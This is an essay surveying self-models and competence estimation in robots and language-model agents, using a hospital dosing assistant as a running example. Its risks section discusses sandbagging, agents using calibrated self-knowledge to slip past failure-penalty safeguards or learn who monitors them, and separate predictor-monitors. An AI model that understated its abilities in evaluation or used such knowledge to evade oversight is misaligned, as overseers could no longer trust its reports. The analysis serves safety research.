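Later robots recovered from damage by other means. In *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, Kano, Sato and colleagues (2017) used decentralized control modelled on the brittle star, which promptly coordinates its remaining arms after losing others. In *Adaptive and Resilient Soft Tensegrity Robots*, a soft robot that had lost a spring ran its learning procedure again. Within 30 trials it found a straight gait, though it moved at 6.5 cm per second, compared with 11.5 before the damage. These are different machines, so the results don't show which method is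 best. But 30 trials is far fewer than hundreds of thousands, so the case for a body model is weaker than it looked in 2006.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

A robot can also represent its competence directly. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that chooses both an action and how much human involvement it needs. At the four levels of involvement, a person performs the action, approves it beforehand, supervises it and takes over if necessary, or lets the robot act alone. For each situation, the planner stores the probability that the person will approve, refuse or take over, and updates it after every response. It then looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, which includes a penalty for using the person's time. The robot must ask permission before trying a level of autonomy it hasn't yet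 been allowed to use.

In a simulation, a robot delivered packages across a campus with busy crossings and doors it could not always open. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 150th, it performed 87.5% alone and left the rest to a person. Learning this took about 275 responses, all from help the robot needed anyway.

However, the planner counts the supervisor's responses, not the robot's successes. Basich and colleagues define competence for the person and the robot together, and acknowledge that the robot will be only as competent as the supervisor believes it is. If a supervisor wrongly thinks the robot can't open heavy doors, the robot will learn to avoid them. A hospital assistant that learned from nurses' approval would likewise learn which answers nurses accept, and nurses might accept a wrong dose that sounded plausible.

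The planner also depends on which features of the world it represents. Suppose a supervisor lets the robot open light doors but not heavy ones, and the robot records only whether a door is closed. The supervisor's approvals and refusals will seem random to it. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich et al., 2020) describes a method for fixing this. The method looks for situations where the responses are mixed, searches the robot's unused sensor data for a feature that separates approvals from refusals, and adds the feature if it improves predictions on data held back for testing. In simulations with varied deliveries, the improved robot chose the best level of autonomy in nearly every situation. When it repeated a single delivery, it never discovered that visibility mattered at crossings, because it used only one crossing.

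Even with the right features, a record of past failures is of little use in a new place. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) compared two robots in places they had never seen. One counted its failures on each stretch of its map and avoided the stretches where it often failed. The other also had a network that checked camera images for things likely to mislead its depth estimates, such as surfaces without texture, and predicted whether they would cause a failure.

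| Setting | Tasks | Completed with failure counts only | Completed with failure prediction as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 73% | 100% |
| Real robot on a whole floor of a building | 20 | 80% | 100% |
| Simulated car | 100 | 83% | 97% |

The robot that relied on counts could avoid a place only after failing there, and some failures, such as collisions, ended the task. The predictor learned about its camera system's weaknesses in one place and used what it learned in another. A network trained directly on whole images predicted failures about as well in the familiar environment but much worse in a new one. The comparison with the robot that relied on counts shows that adding a signal from the current situation to a record improves on the record alone. It doesn't show how much the record adds to the signal, because Rabiee and colleagues didn't test the predictor without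 the record.

### Machine self-confidence

A robot that plans with a model of the world can estimate its chances of success by simulating the task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues made this estimate part of a broader measure called machine self-confidence in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024). The measure has five parts: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning method, the accuracy of the robot's model of the world, how well the robot has understood the user's aims, and its experience with similar tasks. They worked out how to compute only the first two. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out that the robot can derive its scores from information it already uses for planning, so experts don't have to rate every possible scenario in advance.

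To assess the expected outcome, the robot simulates the task many times and compares the results with a standard chosen by the user. In simplified form, the comparison is

Ratio = (chance of meeting the standard × average margin) / (chance of missing it × average shortfall)

Suppose the user wants a delivery within 60 seconds. In 80 of 100 simulations the robot arrives 10 seconds early, and in the other 20 it arrives 40 seconds late. The ratio is (0.8 × 10) / (0.2 × 40), or 1, even though the robot would succeed 80% of the time. If the late deliveries were only 10 seconds late, the ratio would be 4. The score reflects how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. This makes the score useful for deciding whether to proceed, but it will mislead a user who reads it as a probability of success.

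*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether such scores help people. Its 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot past craters, either by steering it or by letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot displayed a message such as "good confidence". Participants failed less often and abandoned more tasks when they saw accurate messages than when they saw none. Abandoning a hopeless task was sensible because it lost them three points, while failing lost them five. Reported trust in the robot didn't rise significantly.

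Some participants saw random messages, but Conlon and colleagues left those participants out when they compared failures. The result therefore doesn't show whether the messages' accuracy mattered, or whether any message about confidence would have made people more careful.

An assessment made before a task can also go out of date during it, for instance if debris falls across the route. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot compares each observation with its predictions by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes it had predicted to be less likely than the one it observed. A low total means the observation was very unexpected, and if the total falls below a set threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task again. This saves computation because the robot reassesses itself only when an observation suggests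 that its chances of success have changed.

### A competence record for a language-model agent

A language-model agent usually has no reliable simulator of a hospital or an office, so it can't estimate its chances of success by simulating the task. It can keep a competence record instead. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes a design for such a record but doesn't implement it.

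When a question arrives, the assistant first sorts it into a type. The choice of types matters as much as it did for the robot's doors. Suppose the assistant has a single type for all dosing questions. Of every 100 such questions, 90 are about adult doses, which it gets right 99% of the time, and 10 are about neonatal doses, which it gets right 40% of the time. Its recorded accuracy for the type will be about 93%, and it will use that figure even when the question is about a newborn. Someone has to notice that newborns need a separate type.

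Next, it looks up its results for that type. A new type starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the estimated chance of success is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

If the assistant has checked ten pairs of drugs for interactions and got seven right, the estimate is 8/12, or 0.67. Ten cases are not much evidence, so 95% of the distribution is spread over success rates from 39% to 89%.

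The record gives every question of the same type the same estimate, so the assistant then combines it with an uncertainty signal for the question at hand. A simple method is to average the two. Rabiee and colleagues' robot instead updates its estimates with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds would give

combined odds = signal odds × record odds / average odds

Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of all questions, or odds of 4. The signal for this pair of drugs is 40%, or odds of 2/3, and the record gives 67%, or odds of 2. The combined odds are 1/3, a 25% chance of being right. An equal average of the two estimates would be 53%, which is higher because it doesn't account for both being below the usual 80%. But Bayes' rule assumes that the signal and the record are separate evidence. If the signal is low only because drug interactions are hard for the assistant in general, the formula counts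 the same weakness twice.

The assistant then uses the thresholds to decide whether to answer or hand over. In the design for personal agents, the agent can choose from more actions, including looking something up, using a tool and asking for clarification. For each action, it multiplies the chance of success by the value of success and subtracts the risk and cost.

Finally, once a pharmacist has checked the answer, the hospital's software adds the result to the record. The assistant's opinion of its own answer must not count, or each confident mistake would raise its estimated competence. In the proposed design, outside services write the authoritative entries, and a result counts for less if the task was only loosely similar or the person or program checking it is unreliable.

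Questions the assistant hands over produce no result to record, so an assistant that starts badly could stop answering a type of question altogether, and its record would never show that it had improved. The hospital could have it answer these questions privately and compare its answers with the pharmacist's. Like the delivery robot's requests for permission, this lets the system gather evidence without acting on an ability it may not have.

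### What retraining does to the record

Suppose the developer retrains the assistant and it becomes nearly perfect at checking drug interactions. Starting from seven successes and three failures, it needs 28 successes in a row before the estimate reaches 36/40, or 0.9. With a longer record, the estimate rises even more slowly because the old results outweigh the new ones.

A record can instead discount old results by moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 after each success and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each failure. Or it can discard them by starting again from Beta(1,1) after every update to the model.

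| Treatment of old results | Successes in a row needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Keep all 10 results, of which 7 were successes | 28 |
| Keep all 100 results, of which 70 were successes | 208 |
| Move a tenth of the way each time, starting from 0.67 | 12 |
| Start again from Beta(1,1) | 8 |

A slow fall in the estimate is more dangerous than a slow rise, which only causes needless handovers. If the record is 36 successes in 40 attempts and retraining destroys the skill, the assistant must fail 32 times in a row before the estimate drops to 0.5. With the fixed step of a tenth, six failures are enough. But the fixed step also keeps the estimate from ever settling. A single failure takes it from 0.9 to 0.81, and it needs seven successes to recover.

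The proposed design includes a recommendation to discount or recheck the record after any major change to the model, its tools or its environment. Rechecking is better where the developer has test questions with known answers, because the new model can answer them all before the hospital uses it, and the evidence doesn't have to come from patient cases.

### Tests with language-model agents

Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, tested a system that combines each agent's record with its stated confidence. Its three agents specialize in reasoning, finding information and writing code, and all are versions of GPT-4 with different instructions. The agents receive tasks in turn, whatever the subject. Each agent rates its confidence before starting, and the system calculates a weighted average of this rating (60%) and the agent's past success on that type of task (40%). If the score is below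 0.5, the other agents assess themselves and the one with the highest score takes over. If no agent reaches 0.5, all three answer and vote.

In one example, the coding agent received a programming task that required probability theory. Its confidence of 45% and its past success rate of 27% on such problems gave it a score of 0.38. The reasoning agent scored 0.72, took the task and solved it.

On 700 tasks that Wang and Shu created for the evaluation, the full system got 82.4% right. It beat AutoGen, the best of the other systems that divide work between agents, by 8.7 percentage points, and a majority vote of all three agents by 5.3 points.

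| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full system | 82.4% |
| Without learning from results | 79.2% |
| Without stated confidence | 78.1% |
| Without handing over | 77.3% |
| Majority vote | 77.1% |
| AutoGen | 73.7% |
| Agents simply take turns | 61.8% |

The record itself accounts for the 3.2-point difference between the first two rows, or about 22 tasks. Wang and Shu ran each test only once, so some of this could be chance. The system also updated its record during the test by comparing its answers with the correct ones, feedback that a majority vote doesn't use. It is hard to explain why the result without handovers differs from the last row by more than 15 points, since in both cases each agent seems to have to do whatever task it receives in turn. The experiment is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

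The way the system combines its two estimates also limits the record's influence. When the estimates differ by more than 0.3, the system raises the threshold by a fifth of the difference. If an agent is 90% confident about a type of task on which it succeeds 40% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.6, but the combined score is 0.70, so the agent goes ahead. With these settings, the hospital's assistant would still give the baby's dose, because its confidence would outweigh its record.

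In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of whether agents use competence records, though the records described other agents. They gave 11 models long tasks that required tools and let each model pass parts of the work to the others. Each model did the tasks both without profiles of its peers and with several versions of them. One profile showed that Claude Opus 4.7 had passed 9 of 11 tests of following a company's policy.

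Across 23,375 tasks, the profiles made no detectable difference to average performance, but they did affect which peers models chose as helpers. Without profiles, models chose the peer with the best record for the relevant skill 14.2% of the time. This rose to 29.5% when they could look up profiles based on past results as needed, but only to 20.8% when the same information was also in their instructions from the start, perhaps because a list of names at the top led models to choose without reading the details.

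The improvement in choosing helpers is smaller than it sounds, because the number of handovers that Gao and colleagues scored fell from 339 without profiles to 122 with profiles on request. The number that went to the best peer also fell, from about 48 to about 36. Looking up profiles seems to have discouraged poor handovers more than it encouraged good ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that ideal handovers could raise success by 15 to 31 percentage points, but this is an optimistic limit because it assumes that the best peer takes over the whole task and does as well as it did in earlier tests.

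Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent needs to know its own abilities as well as those of others, because it may do better to keep a task than to delegate it. *DecisionBench* tested only knowledge of others. Still, if good information about their peers doesn't help agents complete more tasks, developers shouldn't assume that information about the agents' own abilities would be enough to change the results.

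### Comparing four designs

A developer who wants an agent to respect its limits has at least four options. The one that takes the least work is to set a threshold on an uncertainty signal that the model already produces. The developer can also train a separate predictor of correctness, keep a competence record outside the model, or train the model on its own results until it can describe its abilities. No study has compared all four on the same tasks, so the table is based on separate experiments and on how the methods work.

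| Design | New types of task | Combined tasks | After retraining | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty signal with a threshold | Gives an estimate but misses confident errors | Covers the whole task but is often too high | Changes with the model, so the threshold needs rechecking | Gives a number without a reason |
| Outside correctness predictor | Works best near its training questions | Needs marked examples of combinations | Needs new marked answers | Easy to test but hard to explain |
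| Record outside the model | Has no entry | Gives a rough range from separate entries | Out of date until new results arrive | Every figure leads back to cases |
| Self-model trained into the model | Might generalize, with little evidence so far | Could consider both skills, but untested | Out of date until further training | Hard to inspect or correct |

The uncertainty signal is more useful for new types of task, since Yax and colleagues found that a model's estimate of its own consistency carries over to unfamiliar subjects, while a record of past results is no help until results come in. Rabiee and colleagues' experiment suggests using both, with the signal covering new situations and the record correcting it in familiar ones. A self-model trained into the model could in principle do both jobs alone, but vision-language models trained on their own results learned no more about their particular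 weaknesses than they did from another model's results.

For combined tasks, a record can at least give a range for the success rate. If the assistant succeeds at 90% of dose calculations and 80% of pharmacology questions, it will get both parts right between 70% and 80% of the time, depending on how often the two failures coincide. If they are independent, the figure is 72%. The assistant may still do worse than this range on the combined task, because neither entry measures its ability to fit the two parts together. A separate entry for combined tasks would measure this, but the possible combinations soon outnumber the available results.

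Retraining is a problem for every design. The uncertainty signal comes from the current model, but training can distort it, as Kadavath and colleagues found. A record can carry a date and a model version, so software can discount it automatically. Knowledge trained into a model has no date or version label, and it can become outdated, as the models that underestimated their own general capability show.

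A record is also the easiest design to audit. *DecisionBench*'s profiles show the number of tests behind each percentage, so a reader can see that 9 out of 11 is thin evidence. A pharmacist who disagrees with an entry can look up the cases and correct any that were wrongly marked. Machine self-confidence has a similar aim, and *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes its score as a traceable combination of several factors. By contrast, if a model has learned from training that it is bad at neonatal doses, nobody can find a specific entry for that knowledge or change it without risking changes elsewhere.

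### When an explicit self-model is worth building

A record is most useful for frequently recurring work whose results are easy to check and in which the agent confidently repeats the same kind of mistake. An assistant that is sure of its neonatal doses but wrong six times in ten gives little warning through its uncertainty signal. Ten checked answers would lower the record's estimate of its accuracy to 5/12, or 42%. Showing that the assistant is safe takes much longer, since reaching the 99% that the hospital might require for a baby's dose would take 98 successes without a failure. On rare and dangerous tasks, an assistant may never accumulate enough successes for its record to justify letting it proceed, although the record can quickly justify stopping it.

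Simpler methods should do about as well in many other cases. A record adds little for one-off questions that belong to no clear type, or for programming tasks where the agent can run reliable tests on its work. If the only decision is whether to release an answer, an outside predictor may work better, since Xiao and colleagues' predictor improved abstention using results mostly from other models. Even where a record is useful, the assistant doesn't need to see it, because the hospital's software can read it and block the answer.

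The strongest reason to give the system access to its own record is that it can then plan around its weaknesses. A program that checks finished work can only release it, reject it or pass it on, while an agent that considers its weaknesses beforehand may find another way to do the job. Rabiee and colleagues' robot chose routes with fewer surfaces that would confuse its cameras, and Bongard and colleagues' robot found a new gait after its body was damaged. An assistant with a poor record at arithmetic could plan to use a calculator, though for a weakness this obvious the hospital could require a calculator for every dose. A self-model becomes worth building when an agent has so many tasks, tools and helpers that nobody could write a rule for each combination.

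## Costs and risks of building accurate self-models

An agent with many tasks, tools and helpers has the most to gain from knowing its limits, but it could also do the most damage with that knowledge. The kind of estimate of its own competence that leads a hospital's AI assistant to refer a neonatal dosing decision to a human would equally help an agent working for a criminal, or pursuing a goal its developers never intended, to attempt only what it can do successfully.

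### Better choices for a harmful agent

Barkan and colleagues analyse this problem in *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* (2025), a post that accompanies their experiments. They use a more general version of the contract game, in which the agent accepts every job whose estimated chance of success is above some threshold. The average profit per job offered is

Profit = f × a × r − (1 − f) × b × c

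Here the agent can do a fraction f of the jobs, and it accepts a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest. Each success earns r and each failure loses c.

Suppose a success earns 1 point. One contractor, Blunt, accepts 70% of the jobs it can do and 30% of those it can't. Another, Sharp, accepts 60% of the jobs it can do and 2% of those it can't. The last three columns give the average net points per job offered.

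| Jobs the agent can do | Cost of a failure | Blunt | Sharp | Perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 9 | −1.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A contractor that declines every job earns 0, so accepting some jobs is better only if a / b is greater than (1 − f)c / (f × r). This threshold is 1 in the top row and 9 in the other two. Sharp's ratio is 30, so it makes money in all three rows. Blunt's is about 2.3, so it makes money only in the top row, where failures are cheap and half the jobs are within its ability.

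Many safeguards work by penalizing failure. An audit doesn't catch every fraud, but the penalty deters people who can't predict which frauds will succeed. An agent that judges its chances as well as Sharp does has less reason to be deterred, even if it is no better than Blunt at the jobs themselves. The post applies similar reasoning to an evaluation and to a system under human monitoring, and concludes that current models' self-knowledge, though poor, is already good enough to affect the risk.

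In the contract model, the benefit to the agent was small. With half the tasks solvable and equal stakes, GPT-4.1's own estimates would have led it to accept every contract and earn nothing. A threshold fitted to its actual results raised the profit to about 0.1 per contract, compared with 0.5 for perfect self-knowledge. Even fitted thresholds didn't help the models when they could solve nearly all or nearly none of the tasks. After adjusting for general capability, Barkan and colleagues found no trend towards greater risk in eight of nine comparisons across three model families and three scenarios. These models are now old, and the researchers warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

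Overconfidence is therefore an accidental safeguard, and training that improves calibration would weaken it. But it is a poor safeguard to preserve, because an overconfident agent also harms honest users, as the irreversible actions in *Agents of Chaos* illustrate. Self-knowledge helps an agent use its existing skills to pursue its existing aims, but doesn't give it a harmful aim or the skill to pursue one. The objection is therefore strongest for agents with dangerous skills and weak for an assistant that only answers questions about doses.

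### Keeping the record from the agent

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off, because the people responsible for an agent can use its competence record without showing it to the agent. This works well when the only decision is whether to release, block or hand over a piece of work, and when the people who control the record have good intentions.

Withholding detailed records of an agent's performance on dangerous tasks from the agent doesn't protect against a user who wants to misuse it. Such a user could supply the fitted threshold in the contract model. Someone with data on a model's past successes can correct for its overconfidence, even if the model remains overconfident. A developer worried about misuse would therefore also have to restrict which people can see the records.

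An agent that remembers past tasks may also work out some of the record for itself, by counting its failures and noticing which questions the software always takes away. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* adds that future models will probably read research reporting that language models are overconfident, and may lower their estimates as a result. Such a general finding wouldn't tell an agent which attempts to avoid.

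The main drawback of withholding the record is that the agent can't plan around its weaknesses, and such planning was the strongest reason for giving it access. A compromise is to show it only the entries it needs. An assistant that knows it is bad at neonatal doses can arrange for a pharmacist's help early, and it learns almost nothing from that entry about its chances at unrelated tasks. By contrast, a self-model trained into the model is attractive because it might generalize to unfamiliar tasks, but those could include tasks that nobody wants the agent to attempt. Such training might also teach the agent about its situation, such as who is monitoring it, and it is not yet clear whether developers can separate that knowledge from knowledge of its competence.

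### Relying on what a system reports about itself

A system that knows its abilities could also deliberately understate them when people evaluate it, as Liu and colleagues warn.

Because an assistant can fail deliberately, its claim of inability is much weaker evidence than its claim of ability. If the assistant says it can calculate neonatal doses, a hospital can give it 100 cases and mark the answers. If it says it can't and then gets the cases wrong, the hospital learns only that it didn't give the right answers this time. A competence record has the same limitation because it counts deliberate and real failures alike.

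A system's report of low ability isn't evidence of deceit, since GPT-5 may have denied knowing facts out of caution. Self-reports can still help decide when to hand work over, but they aren't suitable as proof that a system is too weak to be dangerous. For that, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation.

In an honest system, the same knowledge can make evaluation easier. Liu and colleagues point out that models able to describe their own learned behaviour could help people find biases from training, or signs that someone had tampered with the training data. But self-knowledge makes a dishonest system's reports more misleading, so developers can't treat progress on self-knowledge as progress on honesty.

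Relying on self-reports also carries more ordinary risks. According to Liu and colleagues, a model can judge itself well in one field and badly in another, so nurses who had learned to trust the assistant's confidence about adult doses might extend that trust to neonatal ones. The survey also cites preliminary evidence that asking a model to state its confidence can make it easier to argue out of its beliefs. If that held for the assistant, a doctor who insisted on the wrong dose might persuade it to drop a correct answer.

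### Moral status

Another objection is that building self-knowledge into machines might create something that can suffer, if knowing oneself is part of being conscious. Dehaene and colleagues regarded self-monitoring as one of two kinds of processing that make up consciousness.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues asked what each of several scientific theories of consciousness would require of a machine. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they derived 14 indicators and concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building systems that satisfy the indicators.

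Butlin, Long and colleagues list metacognitive monitoring as an indicator of consciousness because of higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects that they report not seeing. On a higher-order theory, their brains process the image but don't represent that they are seeing it. A process that monitors perception and separates reliable signals from noise might supply that representation. The list also includes a form of agency, which *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes. A system has it if a general process for forming beliefs and choosing actions guides what it does, and if it is strongly disposed to update its beliefs in response to metacognitive monitoring.

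A narrow competence estimator has little of what the indicators of consciousness describe. A probe that predicts whether a dose is right doesn't need to represent the assistant as being in any state, because the prediction can be entirely about the dose. The result goes to software that routes questions, and no general belief system has to change in response. A competence record is only a table of results. Liu and colleagues note that metacognition doesn't necessarily require consciousness. An agent that consulted an integrated image of itself whenever it revised its beliefs and plans would come closer to meeting the indicators, though meeting one or two of them would still be weak evidence of consciousness.

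*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses higher-order theories of consciousness to predict that removing an artificial agent's self-model would make its confidence a worse guide to its errors but leave its task performance intact. That result would support the claim that the agent's confidence depends on its self-model, but it would be poor evidence about consciousness. If designers route an agent's confidence through one component, removing that component will make the confidence less reliable whichever theory of consciousness is true.

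In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on some of this research until 2050. It would ban research that directly aims at synthetic phenomenology, the artificial creation of conscious experience, or knowingly risks producing it. His main worry is that people could create suffering in machines and then copy it on a vast scale.

The hospital's competence record clearly doesn't aim at consciousness. Whether a project knowingly risks creating it depends on how likely the researchers think it is, but Metzinger's account of suffering suggests that the record is safe. He gives four necessary conditions for suffering: the system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that feel bad to it, and be unable to recognize that its self-model is only a model. The record is further from meeting these conditions than the word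 "self-model" suggests. On the third condition, a low estimate such as 40% doesn't have to feel bad. On the fourth, an assistant that reads the record receives it as data, with a date and a model version attached.

The moratorium would be more relevant to the largest self-models that advocates describe, especially if designers added states that worked like distress at failure. This is a reason to build the smallest self-model that does the job, but a weak reason to leave the assistant without an estimate of its own accuracy.

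### Calibration without an agent

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the article on wise machines that recommends self-models, also leads research on getting calibrated answers from a system that isn't an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through the probabilities it gives. It would have no memory from one question to the next and no built-in awareness of its situation.

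The system would generate theories that explain its data, then average their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. Suppose two equally good theories put the risk from a neonatal dose at 60% and 2%. The average is 31%, which would be enough to stop the prescription. A model that used only the second theory would output 2%, without good reason to prefer that theory.

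Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal mathematically. Their Predictor always gives a probability, and separate software, which they call a scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by a set limit or more. If giving a dose in an answer would raise the chance of harm to the baby from 2% to 6%, the log-odds would rise by 1.14, and a scaffold with a limit of 1 would withhold the answer. This rule is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false if the baby needs the drug immediately.

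This design puts monitoring and control in separate parts. Training does not reward or penalize the Predictor for what happens when people use its answers, so it gives the Predictor no direct incentive to understate an agent's ability.

The design still includes some self-knowledge, however. A neural network with limited computing power only approximates the ideal average over theories, and the 2025 paper proposes training Scientist AI to estimate how much to trust its own outputs. The scaffold could then use a stricter limit where the network is likely to be inaccurate. This estimate of the network's own error is a modest self-model, close to a correctness estimate.

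The Predictor also has to model the effects of its own forecasts. Suppose the hospital asks for the chance that a prescription will be right when it reaches the baby. If the forecast is below 50%, a pharmacist checks the prescription and it is right 95% of the time. Otherwise nobody checks it and it is right 40% of the time. No forecast can be correct once the nurses have seen it, because a forecast of 40% raises the actual chance to 95%, and a forecast of 95% leaves it at 40%. In such cases the 2026 paper allows the scaffold to release the forecast closest to being correct. Here that is 50%, which is only 10 points too high but leaves the prescription unchecked. The 2025 paper describes another option, asking for the probability assuming nobody sees the answer. This gives 40%, so the pharmacist checks the prescription.

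Predicting success on whole tasks is a harder test, because success depends on how a particular agent behaves over many steps. Scientist AI could estimate how likely an agent with certain tools is to finish a job, just as it would estimate anything else about the world. The predictor doesn't in principle have to be the agent, and Xiao and colleagues' outside predictors did well on single answers. However, Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were overconfident, which shows that separating the predictor from the agent doesn't by itself produce good estimates.

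Even if calibration doesn't require a self that acts, the predictor would also need evidence about the agent to predict its success. If a developer retrained the agent last week, the predictor's fixed training data wouldn't reflect the change, so someone would have to include the agent's recent results in the question. Someone would therefore still have to keep a record of the agent's competence, although neither the agent nor the predictor would have to store it.

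The case for Scientist AI is so far theoretical. The 2026 paper proves a safety result under assumptions and leaves empirical tests to later work. The result covers harms that would take many coordinated errors, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A single wrong dose for a premature baby would usually be a mistake of that kind. The paper also leaves open whether agents built around the Predictor would be safe. A hospital would still need such an agent to carry out its medication review, because the Predictor only forecasts. The 2025 paper adds that a predictor guarding an agent must be at least as capable as the agent, so the hospital would need a second system at least as capable as the first.
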